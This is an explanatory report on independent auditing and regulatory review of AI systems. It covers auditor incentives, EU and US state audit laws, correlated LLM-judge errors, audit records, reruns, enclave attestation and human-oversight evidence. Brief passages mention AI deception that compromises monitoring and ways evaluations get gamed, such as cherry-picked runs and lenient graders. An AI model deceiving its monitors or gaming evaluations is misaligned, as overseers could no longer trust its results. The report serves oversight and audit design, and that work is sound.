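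After the crashes, the FAA took over issuing the final airworthiness certificate for each new 737 MAX. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume this work for some aircraft, with the company and the agency issuing certificates in alternate weeks. If the FAA records the defects that airlines find after delivery, comparing the aircraft Boeing certified with those the agency certified could provide some useful evidence.

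### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Using an outside evaluator doesn't make a test independent if the applicant hires the evaluator. The best evidence comes from Gujarat, India, where factories with high pollution potential must submit an environmental audit every year. The factories chose and paid their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement over two years (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

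The original system had reasonable formal safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, an audit firm could serve the same factory for at most three years in a row, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification. Yet factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, less than it usually cost to take the readings, and some auditors had apparently not taken them.

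The experiment covered all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to a new system with four features:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- A separate technical agency repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits.
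- In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat readings.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 80%, or 23 percentage points. Factories also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

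Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time. Duflo and colleagues compared each auditor's reports under the two and found that auditors reported more truthfully when the factory no longer chose and paid them and someone might repeat their measurements. The new system therefore did not work simply by attracting more honest people.

The experiment can't show which of the four features mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. They have some non-experimental evidence that tying pay to accuracy helped. A regulator that adopts only the central fund, or only the repeat visits, shouldn't expect the full 80%. The repeat visits also depended on another agency being able to measure the same chimney a couple of weeks later. Repeating an AI evaluation is easy if the evaluator kept the exact configuration, but it is much harder to establish the right answer when experts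 disagree about what is dangerous.

Credit ratings provide weaker evidence of the same kind. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies. The companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies probably had more business at stake.

Officials elsewhere can copy one of the researchers' checks with almost no effort. If the approval threshold is 90 and far more applicants score 91 than 89, someone may be adjusting the results. Applicants may also be improving their products until they just pass, as the threshold is meant to encourage, so officials should repeat some of the tests with scores near the threshold before accusing anyone.

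A regulator could also apply the idea of accuracy pay to AI evaluators. Under deVadoss's proposal, the secret sample of real use would show how often a system actually failed, and the regulator would score the evaluator on how close its estimate had been. The evaluator would then do best to report the failure rate it expected.

### Audit rules for AI in Europe, California and Illinois

Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, a company must show that a high-risk AI system meets the Act's requirements before selling it, a process called conformity assessment. For most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as screening job applicants or grading exams, the company does the assessment itself. It checks its own quality management and technical documents, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark. Certain biometric systems must be assessed by a notified body, an outside organisation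 designated by a national authority, unless the company has fully applied the official technical standards. AI in products such as medical devices follows the assessment rules for those products, which often require a notified body.

The rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Separate rules require developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, but not to obtain approval.

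A notified body must be independent of the company, but the company usually chooses and pays it. The Act makes a sensible exception for biometric systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, where a public authority takes the notified body's place. deVadoss also objects that the Act doesn't specify how confident anyone must be that a system meets the requirements. Two notified bodies could therefore demand very different numbers of trials, and a company could prefer the one that demands fewer.

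In the United States, the main audit rules for AI developers come from the states. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but doesn't require an outside audit. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach as letting companies design and disclose their own practices while government bodies verify their claims.

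California enacted two more laws in September 2026 to regulate auditors. SB 813 creates a status called "independent verification organization" for auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The state's Government Operations Agency has until January 2028 to publish the criteria for this status and the procedures for suspending or ending it. Senator McNerney's office calls the framework voluntary, and under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to hire such an auditor. Developers may still choose to pay for an audit, because one done under the state's standards is relevant, though not conclusive, evidence in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system.

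From January 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone who audits AI controls mandated by state law to register. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors can't review their own work or negotiate for a job with the company during the audit. An earlier version would have barred them from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards. The final version is weaker because an auditor can give a company a favourable report and apply for a job there within days.

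Illinois went further with SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026. It requires large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* contrasts this duty with the laws in California and New York. The audit clause in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* comes from the version that the Senate passed. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists no later House amendments, and DLA Piper (2026) quotes the same wording from the enacted law.

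| Rule | Who chooses the evaluator | What the evaluator certifies | Who may remove the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, self-assessment | No outside evaluator | The company itself declares that the system meets the Act's requirements | No one, but national authorities can challenge the declaration |
| EU AI Act, notified body | Usually the company | That the company's quality management and technical documents meet the requirements | The national authority that designated it |
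| California SB 53 | The developer, if it wants one | Nothing | No provision, since the law requires no evaluator |
| California SB 813 | The developer, if it wants one | The law prescribes no certificate | The Government Operations Agency, under procedures due by 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | The developer | That the audit followed the law's rules; the report also covers whether the company kept to its own safety standards | The same agency, after notice and a chance to correct or contest the problem; the state accountancy board investigates licensed accountants |
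| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The results of an audit of whether the developer substantially complied with the law's rules on safety frameworks | The audit clause gives no state body this power |

None of the American audits certifies that a model is safe. An Illinois auditor checks whether the developer has a safety framework and follows it, but the developer decides which capabilities the framework treats as dangerous. An auditor could truthfully report full compliance by a company that had set its danger threshold far too high. The American laws also don't make the audit a condition of release. An official deciding whether to approve a model could treat a clean Illinois audit as evidence that the company follows its framework, but she would still have to judge whether the framework is strict enough.

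California and Illinois both forbid paying an auditor according to the result, and Illinois also forbids the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other. These rules deal with the crudest conflicts but leave in place the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. Even without a bonus, an auditor has a reason to write a favourable report if it may lose next year's contract over an unfavourable one. The pressure may be greater in AI, because only a few companies are large enough to need the Illinois audit, so losing one client could cost an auditor much of its income. The Illinois audit clause doesn't limit how many years an auditor can serve the same developer, whereas Gujarat had a three-year limit even before the experiment.

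Illinois could move closer to the Gujarat experiment without building its own testing laboratory. It could collect the audit fees into a fund, assign auditors at random from an approved list and pay a second auditor to repeat part of each year's work. Random assignment is harder when only a handful of firms are qualified and some will already have advised the developer. The state could begin with the repeat audits, which would work even with two or three qualified firms.

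### When every checker uses a similar model

An evaluator with no financial ties to the applicant can still make the same mistakes as the applicant. An applicant may use a language model to test its product, an outside evaluator may use another to grade the answers, and the regulator may use a third to review the file. If the three models were trained on much the same text, they may all miss the same failure.

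*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of benchmark results, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had chosen at random among three wrong options, they would have agreed only a third of the time. Models from the same company tended to make more similar mistakes, but so did larger and more accurate models from different companies. Buying the regulator's model from a different supplier than the applicant's therefore only partly reduces the risk of shared errors, and may become less effective as models improve.

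*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found that language models acting as judges favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own. An applicant that knows which model the evaluator uses as a judge could therefore gain an advantage, perhaps unintentionally, by building its product on a closely related model.

Suppose each of the three checkers misses 20% of serious failures. If their mistakes are unrelated, 0.8% of failures get past all three. Now suppose that half of each checker's misses come from a shared blind spot covering 10% of all failures, and that the rest are unrelated. About 10.1% of failures then get past all three, almost 13 times as many. Adding a fourth or fifth checker with the same blind spot would hardly help, because every checker would still miss that 10%.

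To detect this, an official needs cases with known answers, because checkers that agree could all be right or all be wrong. The agency could plant 200 serious failures, written or confirmed by experts, and count how many each checker misses and how many all three miss. If each checker misses 20% and their mistakes are unrelated, all three should miss the same failure only once or twice. If all three miss 20, the agency should replace one of the checkers with a different method, such as a laboratory measurement, a program that applies a fixed rule, or a specialist who hasn't seen the models' answers.

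## What officials can inspect, rerun and verify

An official can recheck the answers a grader didn't flag, count an applicant's runs or compare the tested configuration with the released one only if someone has kept the records and is required to show them to her. Evaluators rarely keep the records an auditor will want a year later unless they are asked to. The official should therefore specify, before the test starts, which records must be kept and who may examine them.

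### The audit file

The file should begin with an identifier for the configuration, including a hash of the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one digit of the file changes the code. The table lists the other items an auditor needs, each with an error it would help to expose.

| Item | What it contains | Error that stays hidden without it |
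|---|---|---|
| Configuration identifier | Hash of the weights; versions of the tools, filters and safeguards | The applicant releases a different version from the one tested |
| Test items | Every task, and the scenario it came from | The 400 trials are 40 scenarios, each reworded ten times |
| Instructions | Everything the model received besides the task, and the limits on time and attempts | A special warning made the model more cautious than it will be in use |
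| Raw outputs | The full answers, before anyone shortens or marks them | The grader marked a dangerous answer as a refusal |
| Grader version and decisions | The exact grader, its instructions and its mark for each answer | The evaluator switched to a more lenient grader halfway through |
| Excluded runs | Every crashed, abandoned or repeated run, with the reason | The applicant ran the test 50 times and reported the best result |
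| Code | The software that presents the tasks and calculates the score | A bug counts missing answers as passes |
| Change log | Who changed what, when and why | Someone deleted "faulty" tasks after seeing which ones the system failed |

The excluded runs and the change log are probably the easiest items to omit, because the reported score doesn't depend on them. An auditor can often detect a bad grader from the raw outputs, but can't tell from 400 good answers that they came from the best of 50 runs. The regulator should also get a hash of the outputs on the day the test ends, so that anyone could detect a later change to even a single answer.

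A file can contain enough to reproduce a result but too little to judge whether the result deserved any weight. Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, gives an example from fraud detection. A payment scores 0.72 for risk, just below the 0.75 threshold for human review, and later turns out to be fraudulent. Rerunning the program would produce 0.72 again, but an investigator also needs to know why someone chose 0.75 and whether that threshold suited this type of payment. The paper is one researcher's analysis, without a trial in a real organisation, but the distinction seems right. Solozobov also wants people to record this information at the time of the decision, which is sensible because an evaluator who reconstructs the reasons a year later will tend to make them sound better than they were.

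### From reading a report to interviewing staff

In 2024 Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors learn too little if they can only send a model questions and read its answers. They wanted auditors to have access to the model's internals, which they could examine and modify, and to information about how its developer built it. Their argument is still useful to officials because auditors can answer different questions with each kind of access.

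An official who reads a report can check whether the method makes sense and the calculations are correct, but not whether anyone ran the test as described. If she queries the system herself and gets working instructions for a weapon, she has direct evidence that it can produce them, but even a thousand refusals wouldn't prove that it can't. She also can't tell from the answers alone whether she is querying the version that the applicant plans to release.

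An official can rerun the test to find out whether the reported score was typical or a lucky result that the applicant selected. The rerun will repeat any flaw in the test.

Access to a model's internals and training records allows stronger checks. An auditor can search the training data for the test questions, remove the safeguards to see what they were blocking, or retrain the model slightly to see whether a missing ability appears. Reading a model's intentions from its internal calculations is much harder. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what researchers understand about how they do it, and warns that the gap may widen as models grow. Full access to a model's weights also doesn't reveal other models that the company hasn't disclosed.

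Interviews can uncover what nobody wrote down. Boeing's staff knew about the simulator session in which a pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond, and they might have told an FAA interviewer who asked about unfavourable tests. But staff can only describe what they know, and some will protect their employer.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) combines these kinds of access into four AI Assurance Levels for audits of the leading developers. Its cost estimates are very uncertain.

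| Level | Length and access | What it can still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions, with some safeguards switched off; a few internal documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months; partial access to internals, samples of training logs, interviews across departments | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
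| 3, high | Several years; full access to all models and records | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, surprise inspections, checks on the computer chips | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought only Level 1 was achievable immediately. They expected Level 2 to be feasible by mid-year and thought Levels 3 and 4 might follow in 2027 if large investments began soon. They recommended Level 1 as a minimum for advanced AI in general and thought the leading developers should aim for Level 2 soon. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that test AI models and would benefit from more demand for audits, but the paper openly describes what each level misses.

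Level 1 seems too weak to support approving a product that could do grave harm, because auditors take most of the company's statements on trust and the company has an obvious reason to make favourable ones. At Level 2, auditors reproduce a sample of the company's own evaluations, which can expose selective reporting, and check that the model they examined is the one in use.

If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do. An official deciding on an approval is in a stronger position than an auditor, because the applicant needs her permission. If her statute puts the burden of proof on the applicant, she can refuse approval until she has seen the evidence.

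### Why the same model gives different answers

An auditor who reruns a test will rarely get identical results, even if everyone has been honest. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word, or part of a word, and software picks one at random in proportion to those probabilities. If "yes" has a 60% chance and "no" has a 40% chance, two runs will often give different answers. A different early word also changes the probabilities of the words that follow.

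The evaluator can set the software always to pick the most probable word, but rounding may still cause differences between runs. A computer that keeps only three significant digits would round 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, and subtracting 1,000 would then leave 0. If it subtracted 1,000 from 1,000 first and then added 4, it would get 4. Real computers keep more digits, but a model performs billions of additions, and their order can depend on the chip and on how many other users' requests the server is handling. When two words are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks.

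The model may also have changed. A company can update a filter or a search tool without changing the product's name, and a model that searches the web will find different pages next month.

An exact rerun requires the same weights, numerical precision, software, type of chip and grouping of requests. It also needs the same random seed (the starting number from which software generates its "random" choices) and saved copies of anything the model looked up. Usually only the developer, or an evaluator with access to its computers, can arrange this. The effort is worthwhile if an official suspects that someone invented or edited the outputs, because an exact rerun should reproduce genuine outputs word for word.

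For most approvals, statistical agreement is enough. Suppose the applicant reports 8 failures in 400 trials and the auditor finds 15 in a fresh 400. A rough check is to divide the difference by the square root of the total number of failures. Dividing 7 by the square root of 23 gives about 1.5, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. If the auditor found 24 failures, the result would be about 2.8, which chance would produce less than one time in a hundred. The auditor should then look for an excluded run or a change in the configuration. If the auditor reuses the original questions, chance should produce smaller gaps, so even a result of 1.5 deserves some attention.

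Two runs of an evaluation can give similar scores but different results if the scores are close to the pass threshold. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) put 500 prompts to the same compressed version of a Llama model on three set-ups of ordinary processors. Its accuracy was 51.4%, 52.6% and 48.6%, which they attribute to random word choice. With a threshold of 50%, the model would have passed twice and failed once. An uncompressed version with a different context size (the amount of text it can take in at once) scored 58.9%. An official could average several runs to reduce the random variation, but she would still have to decide which version the approval covered.

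Statistical agreement is also the wrong standard for a single dangerous output. If a model gives a dangerous answer on 1% of attempts, there is about a 37% chance that 100 new attempts will produce none. A rerun without a dangerous answer therefore doesn't refute the original output, which is another reason to keep the original.

### Regrading a random sample

An auditor with the raw outputs and the grader's decisions can check a score without running the model again. In the earlier test of 10,000 answers, the automated grader flagged 400, and the legal limit on unacceptable answers was 5%. Experts regrade all 400 flagged answers and a random 1,000 of the other 9,600. They confirm 310 of the flagged answers as failures and find 12 more failures in the random sample.

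Twelve in 1,000 is 1.2%, so the grader probably missed about 115 failures among the 9,600. Adding the 310 gives 425, or 4.25% of all answers. That is within the limit, but 12 is a small number and another sample might have contained 7 or 20. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for this kind of uncertainty, gives the range as

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

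where *p* is the share of failures in the sample, *n* is the sample size and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Here it runs from about 0.7% to 2.1%, or from 66 to 200 missed failures. The overall failure rate could therefore be anywhere from 3.8% to 5.1%, and the auditor can't yet say that the system is within the limit.

Suppose experts regrade another 1,000 answers and again find 12 failures. With 24 failures in 2,000 answers, the range narrows to 3.9%–4.8%, but this covers only the answers in the file. Chance also affected which questions the evaluator asked, and allowing for that raises the upper end to about 4.9%, so the system just passes.

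As with the number of trials, the auditor should decide in advance when to take a second sample. She should also draw the sample herself and hide the grader's marks from the experts, who might otherwise defer to them.

### Proving that a secret test took place

Sometimes the developer wants to keep its weights secret from the evaluator, who in turn wants to keep the test questions secret from the developer. Secure hardware can let them run the evaluation without revealing either. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a part of a computer that encrypts its memory and blocks access even by the machine's owner.

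In the system that Schnabl and colleagues built, the developer and the auditor each load their encrypted material into an enclave, which runs the test and releases only the overall result. The chip then signs an attestation, a statement that links the result to hashes of the model, the test code and the questions, and the enclave publishes it in a public log. Later, a user can get a similar signed statement that an answer came from the tested model.

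This security was expensive in their prototype, which used a small model. Processing 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on a comparable ordinary processor and $0.12 on a graphics chip, so the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the graphics chip. A test with 10,000 answers of 500 tokens each would cost $290 in the enclave. Time may be a bigger obstacle, because one enclave would take about a month to generate those answers, compared with about seven hours on the graphics chip, though several enclaves could share the work. Schnabl and colleagues expect graphics chips with built-in enclaves to cut the cost to as little as five times that of running without an enclave.

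The largest models are still too big for mutually protected evaluations. According to Brundage and colleagues, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have tried these evaluations on advanced graphics chips, but only with small systems that weren't in commercial use. A developer can instead test a compressed copy and get an attestation that it came from the full model. The attestation doesn't prove that the copy behaves like the full model, and the gap between 51.4% and 58.9% is a reason for caution.

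With a cryptographic proof, officials don't have to trust a chip's manufacturer. The developer publishes a hash of its weights, runs the model and produces a mathematical proof that those weights gave that output. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights. But producing the proof is slow. Schnabl and colleagues describe one such system as "orders of magnitude slower" than theirs. Even if a proof made the seven-hour run on a graphics chip only 100 times slower, the run would take about a month.

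Both methods prove that a particular model got a particular score on a particular test, even if the test is full of faulty tasks or the grader misses half the failures. An official should therefore have someone she trusts examine the questions and the grader before the enclave seals them. She should also require the log to show every run, because otherwise an applicant could run the test several times and submit a genuine attestation of only its best result.

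### Auditing 113 rules instead of 21,574 kidneys

For some programs, an auditor can check the rules behind the decisions instead of checking each decision. Pollack, Daillak and colleagues tried this in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), using the allocation of donated kidneys in the United States. Officials normally offer each kidney to patients in order of priority. If they expect too many refusals, they can go outside that order to place the kidney before it deteriorates, but this is unfair to the patients they skip.

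The researchers' program estimates the chance that a patient will accept the kidney within the first 100 offers. They treated losing a usable kidney as twice as bad as skipping the list needlessly, so a kidney should stay in the normal order if this chance is at least two-thirds. The program uses rules learned from past cases, and each rule combines a few facts about the donor. It applies a rule only if its 99% Wilson interval lies entirely on one side of two-thirds. If the program's two sets of rules conflict or neither gives a certain enough result, it leaves the decision to a person.

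In a test on 21,574 past cases, 113 rules settled 20,181 of them and left 1,393 for individual review. The study used a more complex model in place of the human reviewers. With those cases included, the program was right 80.2% of the time, compared with 81.5% for the complex model alone. A reviewer can read 113 rules in a few days, and each correction may affect many patients; one combination of rules, for example, covered 2,077 kidneys.

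The audit was much weaker than the idea behind it. An AI agent carried it out, using 20 papers and guidance documents it had chosen. It recommended keeping 62 rules, referring 43 to doctors and considering the opposite action for 8. One of those 8 rules covered kidneys that had a good overall quality score but came from donors with very high creatinine, a sign of kidney injury. The program would have sent these kidneys outside the normal order, but the agent cited recent studies in which such kidneys often did well.

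That may be correct, but the researchers had told the agent to prioritize rules about creatinine, and unsurprisingly six of the eight concerned kidney injury. They had also encouraged it to be permissive. For most of the other rules, the agent assigned recommendations to groups of similar rules instead of assessing each one, and no doctor checked the results. Pollack and colleagues call the audit exploratory and say it needs clinical validation, so an agency shouldn't treat the 62 retained rules as approved.

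Even a good audit of rules would miss some errors. A sensible rule gives a bad result if someone recorded the creatinine level wrongly, and a rule may work only by coincidence. For example, the program learned a rule about donors shorter than 65 cm, but the real medical reason may be that the donor was a baby. An auditor should therefore also check some individual cases.

The method also requires a program with readable rules. Solozobov estimates that rule-based programs can supply five of the six kinds of record he wants, while systems of cooperating AI agents can reliably supply none. A regulator choosing software for its own reviews could reasonably accept slightly lower accuracy to get rules its staff can inspect.

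### The European Commission's access and staff

The EU doesn't require approval before a company releases a general-purpose AI model, but Article 92 of the AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate one if the developer hasn't given enough information to judge compliance, or to investigate Europe-wide risks. The Commission can do this itself or appoint independent experts. Its AI Office gained enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. Detailed rules on evaluations, including how developers must provide access, followed on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The draft rules let the Commission ask for source code, model weights and access to the computers hosting the model, according to the law firm CMS.

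The Commission began with requests for information, sending the first on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Some requests covered safety, security and outside evaluations, while others concerned training data and copyright, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Companies risk fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Still, the Commission mostly learns only what developers choose to write in their answers. In March, an AI Office official had said that larger developers were hesitant to share information, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU AI Office would like companies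 to be more active on compliance*.

JD Supra's *The EU AI Act*, which predates the 2026 rules, notes that the Act doesn't directly let the Commission interview staff or inspect premises, except when it acts as a market surveillance authority. The Commission could therefore obtain a model's weights but have no right to question an engineer who doubted a test. The exception may help with products such as chatbots, because the AI Office also supervises AI systems built by the developer of the underlying model. The office has opened a whistleblower channel too, but this depends on people choosing to come forward.

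Access is also of little use without staff who can analyse the material. The AI Office has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reported that the office can also consult a panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser from Oxford. But the office has well over 100 responsibilities, and Transformer's earlier article *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* described its difficulty filling senior technical posts.

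Suppose a Level 2 audit takes six specialists four months, or two years of one person's work. If 40 safety staff spent half their time on audits, they could complete about ten a year. That might cover the main developers once, but not every model they release, and it would leave little time for an urgent investigation. Ten such audits would cost at least $10 million at the rates Brundage and colleagues estimate.

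A regulator of this size could collect the full audit file from every company, rerun a random sample of tests and seek deep access only to the models that could do the most harm. It also needs its own computing power and staff who have practised using it, since a team that loads a large model for the first time during an emergency will probably spend the first weeks getting it to run.

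## Making the official's review a real decision

An official with a complete audit file can still approve whatever passes the test without opening the file. Many laws try to prevent this by requiring a person to review the machine's result or make the final decision. Green (2022) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that people usually can't provide the oversight these laws require, and that the requirement can cause harm by making a faulty tool look safe enough to adopt.

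### The argument against relying on human oversight

Ben Green, of the University of Michigan, collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other papers on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 stress that people must keep their discretion, and 7 call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining "meaningful" precisely.

Green argues that policies requiring human review protect people only if reviewers can tell the tool's good results from its bad ones, and most research suggests that they can't. So a government that adopts a doubtful tool because a person will check it accepts the tool's faults without gaining a real safeguard. If the tool then harms someone, the leaders who chose it can blame the reviewer.

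He cites extensive evidence on reviewers' abilities. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches correct at three times the true rate. American judges often overrode risk scores, but frequently to detain people the tool had recommended releasing. In several experiments, explanations of a result made people trust it more even when it was wrong, and automation bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify. Part of the difficulty is that agencies tend to buy software because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to find its mistakes.

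Green supports the claim about blame with examples, including one from Detroit. After police there arrested a man because of a plainly wrong face match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigation, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The claim that oversight rules lead governments to adopt bad tools is harder to prove. Green shows that courts and agencies cite human discretion when they defend a tool, as Wisconsin's Supreme Court did when it allowed risk scores in criminal sentencing. That doesn't show that they would have rejected the tool if they couldn't cite human discretion.

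Green wants agencies to justify a tool in a written report before they use it. They would have to show that the decision suits an algorithm, that the algorithm is trustworthy enough for the stakes, and that people can oversee it. To show that people can oversee it, agencies would run experiments, first with members of the public and then with the staff who will use the tool. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the report. If a decision needs little discretion and the tool is very reliable, Green would rely mainly on the software, since too much human involvement could make the results worse. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the tool is unreliable, people should decide without it.

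In *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement*, a report for a federal body that studies how agencies work, Karanicolas (2024) agrees that a human in the loop is not a satisfactory safeguard, because the review is not always meaningful. But Green's argument is open to reasonable objections. Much of his evidence concerns police, judges and social workers, who may have little time for each case, whereas a drug reviewer has months and a long file. His experiments also need cases with known right answers, and a nuclear regulator has few of those. An elected council may be no better than the agency at spotting a bad tool.

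Field evidence also shows that reviewers sometimes catch a tool's errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined a tool that scores calls to a child welfare service in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Green acknowledges that the staff there overrode many of its erroneous scores. They probably did better than the London police because they had information about the families that didn't come from the tool.

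### How often people follow a wrong result

The most informative recent experiment with language-model advice is reported in *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 125 caseworkers at nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles 45 difficult multiple-choice questions each about the rules for food benefits. These caseworkers help people apply for the benefits but don't decide the applications, so they are a stand-in for officials. A control group of 31 answered unaided. The other 94 also saw suggestions that appeared to come from a chatbot, and the researchers decided in advance how many would be wrong.

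| Share of suggestions that were correct | Caseworkers' average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No suggestions | 49% |
| 53–73% | 57% |
| 80–93% | 73% |
| 96–100% | 76% |

Advice helped caseworkers on average, but wrong suggestions made them much less accurate. On the 35 questions that some caseworkers saw with a wrong suggestion, accuracy was 38% without any suggestion and about 18 points lower with the wrong one. The drop was largest on easy questions, where accuracy fell by roughly two-thirds, though only four of the 35 questions were easy.

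The same caseworkers also rejected good advice. Even with a perfect chatbot, they answered only 65% of the hard questions correctly. They could hardly tell a good chatbot from a bad one, since the correlation between its perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04. They reported following about 70% of suggestions, and their rate of agreement did not change significantly with the chatbot's quality.

Reviewers of an application for approval might do better than these caseworkers. Gosciak and colleagues asked the caseworkers not to look anything up, whereas a drug reviewer can open the trial report. Also, 37% of the caseworkers failed a check on whether they were reading the instructions carefully. But the result is still a reason to worry about reviewers who rely on a summary instead of opening the report.

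Other experiments have found no automation bias. In two of them, participants saw a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, alongside evidence that contradicted it. They were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than from a human expert. Regardless of the source, they tended to follow predictions of poor performance for teachers from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. This is good evidence against a special deference to machines, but it is less reassuring for an agency, because a reviewer who defers equally to algorithms and experts will still accept errors from both.

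The International AI Safety Report (2026) concludes that the size and persistence of automation bias seem to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. An agency therefore can't rely on a figure for automation bias from food benefits or teaching and has to measure it in its own reviewers.

### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency measured a failure of this kind on a much larger scale, though in enforcement rather than approval. Between October 2013 and August 2015, a computer system called MiDAS flagged people for suspected benefit fraud. It settled many cases by itself and passed others to an investigator. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results of the state's later review of 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed.

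| Who made the original finding | Findings reviewed | Share the agency reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported an earlier figure of 93%, which came from a review of only some of the cases. In most of the reversals, people had received money they weren't entitled to but had been wrongly accused of intentional fraud, an accusation that carried a penalty.

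The error rate was about half as high in cases involving an investigator, but the state didn't assign cases to investigators at random, so the two groups may have differed from the start. The review also covered only cases that ended in a fraud penalty, so the table would omit any innocent people investigators cleared, even if there were thousands. Still, 44% of the findings with some human involvement were wrong, nearly 10,000 in all.

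A partial count from earlier in the review helps explain why. By May 2017, the agency had re-examined 14,454 cases with staff involvement and reversed 6,872 of them, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). In 72% of those reversals, the original finding had relied on averaging a person's wages over a whole quarter. Suppose someone earned $5,200 in the first four weeks of a 13-week quarter, lost the job and then claimed benefits. Averaging would show her earning $400 every week, including the weeks when she had no work.

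An investigator who accepted this method would confirm the accusation no matter how carefully he checked the sums. All other reasons together account for only about 13 reversals per 100 cases re-examined. Human review is a weak defence against a faulty rule that the reviewers also apply, so someone has to check the rule before the review starts.

### When review adds errors

Reviewers can also make a tool's results worse. Suppose a tool gives the wrong result on 50 of 1,000 files. Reviewers accept 80% of its errors, which leaves 40. They also wrongly overturn 2% of its 950 correct results, which adds 19. The agency ends up with 59 errors, nine more than if it had followed the tool.

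The same reviewers would improve a bad tool and spoil a very good one.

| Tool's errors in 1,000 files | Errors the reviewers accept | Correct results they overturn | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | about 20 | about 28 |
| 50 | 40 | 19 | 59 |
| 200 | 160 | 16 | 176 |

At these rates, review reduces errors only if the tool is wrong on more than about 91 files in 1,000. In practice, reviewers might learn to leave a good tool's answers alone, although the caseworkers in Los Angeles did not do so during their 45 questions.

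Counting errors gives them all equal weight, but they are rarely equally harmful. If the 10 errors the reviewers caught were false approvals and the 19 they added were false refusals, the review was worthwhile as long as a false approval does at least 1.9 times as much harm as a false refusal. For a drug or a reactor, it probably does far more. An agency could also have a second specialist reread the 29 files on which the reviewers disagreed with the tool. This adds little work, but the specialist should also receive some files on which the reviewers agreed with the tool, or reviewers will learn that agreeing attracts less scrutiny.

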